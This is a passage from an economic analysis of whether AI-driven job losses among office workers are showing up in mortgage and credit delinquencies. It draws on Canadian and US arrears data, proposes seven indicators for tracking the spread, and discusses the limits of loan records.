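Warning signs seem more reliable than they are when we look back only at borrowers who missed a payment. The Bank of Canada (2026) reports that close to 450,000 of the 9 million borrowers missed a mortgage payment in ten years. That is about 0.5 percent a year, or 25 of every 10,000 borrowers in six months. Suppose 6 of those 25 are already behind on a credit card, and so are 150 of the other 9,975. A lender that flags all 156 will be right about 6, or one in 26. The 156 are still about 15 times as risky as the average borrower, so the sign can help a lender decide whom to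 call, but it is a poor basis for refusing credit.

The Canadian pattern might not appear, or might appear late, among displaced professionals. Many would spend their savings before running up credit card debt. Others might borrow against their houses first, as households hurt by competition from Chinese imports did. An indicator for AI displacement should therefore include home equity loans as well as credit cards, even though having a home equity credit line did not help to predict arrears in Canada. Zhao and her colleagues had no data on lost jobs or income, and they name both as the next things to add.

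### Where American arrears are rising

American mortgage arrears have risen mainly in poorer areas. In the poorest quarter of zip codes, the annual rate at which mortgages became at least 90 days late rose from about 0.5 percent in 2021 to nearly 3 percent in late 2025, according to *Where Are Mortgage Delinquencies Rising the Most?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. The rate stayed low in the richest quarter, and the national rate was about 1.3 percent, compared with more than 8 percent around the Great Recession.

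Local job markets seem to explain more of the rise than house prices do. In the counties where unemployment rose most, the rate of new serious arrears increased by nearly 0.6 percentage points in a year, compared with about 0.2 points where unemployment was steady or falling. The link with falling house prices was weaker. This fits Ganong and Noel's finding that people default mostly because they have lost income.

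The newest figures show the same divide. In the Mortgage Bankers Association's survey for the third quarter of 2026, summarized by McBride (2026) in *MBA*, borrowers were behind on 4.42 percent of all mortgages, up from 3.99 percent a year earlier. The rate rose almost a full point, to 11.74 percent, for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which mostly go to people with small down payments or weaker credit. It rose 0.11 points, to 2.73 percent, for conventional loans, which the government doesn't insure.

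If AI were pushing well-paid office workers into default, arrears should be rising in rich areas and on conventional loans. They are rising mostly elsewhere, and the rise in poor areas began before ChatGPT existed. Clerical workers, who are least able to adapt, may well live in some of these poor areas, so AI could have contributed a little, but other causes fit better. The Mortgage Bankers Association points to prices rising faster than wages, the end of pandemic relief programs and high interest rates for recent buyers. Derby (2026) reports in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* that card lenders relaxed their standards during the pandemic, and that many people who got cards then are now behind on payments.

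Yung reports in *Lower Income US Borrowers See Rise In Delinquencies* that arrears were also rising among younger workers and the unemployed in late 2025. This is worth watching because young people in AI-exposed jobs have lost ground since 2022. But it is weak evidence about AI, since younger borrowers also had to resume student loan payments after a long pause.

Whether household delinquency rose in the latest quarter depends on the measure. Derby reports that 5 percent of household debt was delinquent in the third quarter of 2026, up 0.3 points from the second. The New York Fed's *Household Debt Increased Moderately; Delinquency Transition Rates Remain Flat* covers the same quarter. Both can be right because the 5 percent includes all delinquent debt, while the transition rate covers only debt that has just become delinquent. If 100 borrowers fall behind every quarter and the number who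 catch up drops from 100 to 80, the total grows by 20 even though the transition rate is flat. An early warning should use the transition rate, since the total also includes borrowers who fell behind years ago.

### Seven indicators

A small set of indicators can track whether AI displacement is spreading from jobs to lenders. Each needs to be paired with a result that would count against the warning by pointing to a cause other than AI or to a harmless change.

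| Link | Indicator and source | Latest reading | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in exposed occupations (ADP payrolls, Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Up about 10% from November 2022 to June 2026 | An equal fall in less exposed occupations |
| Suppliers | Software revenue contracted more than a year ahead (Workday, from Riley's figures) | Up about 3% in a year | Customers paying by use and spending as much as before |
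| Household debt | New borrowing on cards and home equity by mortgage holders, by metropolitan area (credit bureaus) | No published figure by AI exposure | An equal rise in areas with little exposed work |
| Household debt | Late payments on conventional mortgages (McBride) | 2.73%, up 0.11 points in a year | FHA loans worsening as fast or faster |
| Lenders' losses | Bad loans, capital and costly funding at individual banks (quarterly accounts) | Capital near record levels overall in November 2026 | Losses on bonds or commercial property |
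| Lenders' funding | Withdrawals that private credit funds hold back (The Culled Criterion) | $10.7 billion at 52 funds in the second quarter of 2026 | Equal withdrawals from funds with few software loans |
| Whole system | Debt issued to pay for AI computing (Federal Reserve, from Lichtenberg) | More than $680 billion by October 2026 | Borrowing slows and developers still pay on time |

Employment of people in their late thirties and forties is a better warning sign for lenders than hiring of 22-year-olds, which fell first, because the older group has the mortgages. If the older group's employment starts shrinking in exposed occupations while growing in other occupations, a bank would have perhaps a year before many of them missed payments. The software reading is the weakest of the seven because it comes from one company.

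At present, only withdrawals from private credit funds and borrowing for AI are clearly high, and neither depends on workers being displaced. Conventional mortgages are performing a little worse than a year ago, but FHA loans have worsened far more, which counts against an AI explanation.

Watching more indicators also produces more false alarms. If each of the seven gave a false alarm in 20 percent of quiet years, independently of the others, at least one would go off in 79 percent of quiet years, and at least three in about 15 percent. In practice, indicators tend to rise together in any slowdown, so three at once would happen more often than that.

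The order in which the indicators worsen helps distinguish an AI shock from an ordinary recession. If the argument is right, jobs in exposed occupations should shrink first, then households in the same places should borrow more, and arrears should follow among people with good credit scores. In an ordinary recession, construction and factory workers usually lose their jobs early, and arrears rise first among borrowers who were already stretched. Anyone using these indicators should also set the alarm levels in advance, because it is easy to find a worrying number afterward. For the mortgage indicator, a reasonable alarm level would be a rise of half a percentage point over a year in the late-payment rate on conventional loans, with no similar rise on FHA loans.

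### What loan records leave out

The biggest gap, as Anderson and Kogler point out, is that lenders can't easily tell which of their borrowers do work that AI could take over. American applicants usually give an employer and a job title, but lenders rarely record them in a form that can be analyzed, and nobody updates them when the borrower changes jobs. Credit scores don't fill the gap, because many exposed workers have very high scores.

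Sorting borrowers by location instead of occupation greatly weakens the signal. Suppose displacement raises the default rate of borrowers in exposed jobs by 0.3 percentage points, as in the earlier example of safe and risky homeowners, and leaves everyone else's unchanged. A lender that sorted borrowers by occupation would see the whole rise. If it sorted them by area instead, and 43 percent of borrowers in one area did exposed work against 30 percent in another, the two areas' default rates would differ by only 0.04 percentage points. That is far too small to notice among ordinary local variation. The assumed difference in exposure is about the gap between Anderson and Kogler's scores for Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, and Riverside, inland from Los Angeles.

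Anderson and Kogler used location for a different purpose, a stress test of $196 billion of American mortgages that fall outside the standard federal rules, many of them to self-employed people. They took the rise in unemployment and fall in house prices of the 2008 crisis and moved most of the pain to areas with a lot of exposed work. Defaults over the life of the loans roughly doubled, from 3.6 to 7.4 percent, and losses rose from 0.5 to 2.2 percent. The test can show an investor which loans would suffer most, but not whether the shock is coming, and Anderson and Kogler acknowledge that the exposed areas do worst because they built the scenario that way. (Their firm also sells this kind of analysis.)

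Suggested indicators include local unemployment, the share of people in the labor force and the mix of occupations in each area. The share in the labor force matters because unemployment can fall when people give up looking for work, as it did in November 2026, and an alarm based on unemployment alone would wrongly show an improvement. National figures can also miss a local collapse. When oil prices fell in the mid-2010s, house prices in Houston, Oklahoma City and Calgary dropped by 5 to 15 percent with no visible effect on the national trend.

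Published arrears figures also arrive late. An analyst who loses her job in January and has savings for six months might miss her first mortgage payment in July and be 90 days behind in October. The New York Fed would publish the figures for that quarter in February, thirteen months after the layoff. If her mortgage lender also held her checking account, it could see her salary stop arriving in January.

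Even less data is available outside the banks, and private credit funds can delay defaults by adding unpaid interest to the debt. Correia and his colleagues could test their warning signs on thousands of failed banks with comparable accounts, but nobody has similar records for private funds. The most informative payroll data on AI and jobs belong to a private company, and outsiders see them only when researchers publish.

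Linking existing records would supply some of the missing data on borrowers' occupations. Zhao and her colleagues matched credit files with a regulator's records of individual Canadian mortgages, though only for some lenders. Matching American mortgages with payroll records in a similar way, with names removed, could show whether accountants or programmers had started to fall behind on their payments before the trouble was visible in national figures. It would also raise serious privacy questions, since a lender that could see an occupation's risk might stop lending to the people in it.
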